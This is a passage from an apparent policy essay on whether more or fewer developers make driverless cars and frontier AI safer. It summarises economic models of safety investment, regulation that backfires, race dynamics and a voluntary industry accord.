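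Independent companies may also develop different ways to check safety, such as separate simulators that can expose each other's errors. An engineer whose manager rejects an idea for a safer design can take it to a competitor. If hackers disable one company's fleet, another can still carry passengers. Smith and Wansley add that two competitors could eventually combine their systems. They compare this to aviation, where companies competed on safety for a time and later cooperated on it.

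These benefits shrink if competitors build similar systems. Choi and colleagues find that similarity also makes a premature launch more likely. A head start matters most if the rival's product also turns out to be safe and stays on the market, which is more likely when the two products are alike. But competition can delay a launch when each firm waits to learn from the other's mistakes. Choi and colleagues say their model applies to driverless cars as well as AI models.

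A dominant firm can become careless if it expects protection. Basu and Dixit acknowledge that governments rescue banks whose collapse would hurt everyone else, and that banks take more risks when they expect a rescue. Officials may also find a popular firm hard to restrain. Smith and Wansley recall that Uber established itself in many cities before governments could enforce their rules. When California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, Waymo was still operating. If the state suspended Waymo now, passengers would have few other driverless cars to use, so officials might hesitate.

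*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that the few companies leading AI have reasons to under-evaluate and under-report risks so that they can release models sooner. This is a good argument for outside checks but a weaker one for more competitors, since a company with no rivals would have less reason to hurry.

### When customers or regulators demand safety

Customers can push a developer towards safety even when there is no rival developer to switch to. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a provider that can charge more for a safer model. Its customers are competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. The provider does some safety training and bargains with each firm over its fee, and the firms can then add their own training.

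The provider's training protects every buyer, so it never does less as the number of buyers grows. If the firms pay by subscription and still do some training themselves, the amount of safety data the provider uses is

n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ)),

where m is the number of firms, φ is the provider's bargaining power, ρ measures how well its data transfers to the firms' tasks, and λ/λₚ is the cost of a firm's data relative to the provider's. Suppose φ and ρ are both 0.5 and the data costs are equal. With eight firms n is 4, and with 16 it is 16. The provider and the 16 firms would earn the most in total if n were 64, but the provider stops at 16 because its buyers keep half of the gain.

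Fiercer competition among buyers doesn't always help, because the provider spends less on safety if the buyers' products become more alike and it charges by usage. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice but not catastrophes. Its main analysis has no rival providers, so it supports having many buyers of AI more strongly than it supports having many frontier developers.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer and a specialist that adapts its model, for example for medical use. The two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, revenue equals the level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, the product's safety reaches 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

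If a regulator requires only the specialist to bring the product up to 0.38, the developer can skip safety work, because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38, the developer's profit rises slightly to 0.19, and the specialist's drops to 0.046. Any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this way. If the regulator instead requires 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the finished product, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Both firms gain when both do more, but neither would do more without a guarantee that the other will too.

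The weaker rule hurts a specialist startup and benefits an established developer, much as a moat would, and the public gets a less safe product. Laufer and colleagues assume that firms always comply and that buyers pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models the cost of safety differently and lets the specialists compete, doesn't find that weak rules backfire.

### Whether newcomers meet the same standard

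Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't generally lower their safety standards to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, lawsuits and the damage an unsafe drug does to a company's reputation. Most AI products need no approval, and customers struggle to judge how safe they are.

An extra developer might add little danger if a common standard held. Under Gan's speed limit, the risk with three labs is 6 percent. It would rise to about 8 percent if a fourth lab joined under the same limit and added as much danger as each of the others. Without the limit, a fourth lab raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent.

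A standard that covers safety work but not speed achieves much less. In Gan's model, requiring all three labs to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing cuts the risk only to 54 percent, because they also race harder. Removing one lab cuts it to 53 percent. A safety rule expensive enough to keep the third lab out could therefore reduce the risk about as much by excluding that lab as by making the others do more safety work. This is the best argument for tolerating a moat, but it holds only if Gan's account of the race is roughly right.

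Companies haven't agreed to a common limit on how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits them to internal safety controls and outside auditors. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed. It also covers only the companies that signed it.

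The case for lowering the barrier to entry is stronger for driverless cars. A crash harms the people nearby and can ruin the company responsible, as Cruise's did, and a regulator can stop one fleet without stopping the others. If California kept its safety review while making the evidence cheaper to collect, more competition would probably make the roads safer.

Whether fewer developers would make AI safer depends partly on how close newcomers get to the frontier. A developer a year or two behind puts little pressure on the leaders and could contribute new safety ideas, while one that catches up could speed up the race. Shared safety tests mainly help the followers, but followers may be more tempted to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind their opponent in a laboratory game chose unsafe development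 more often.
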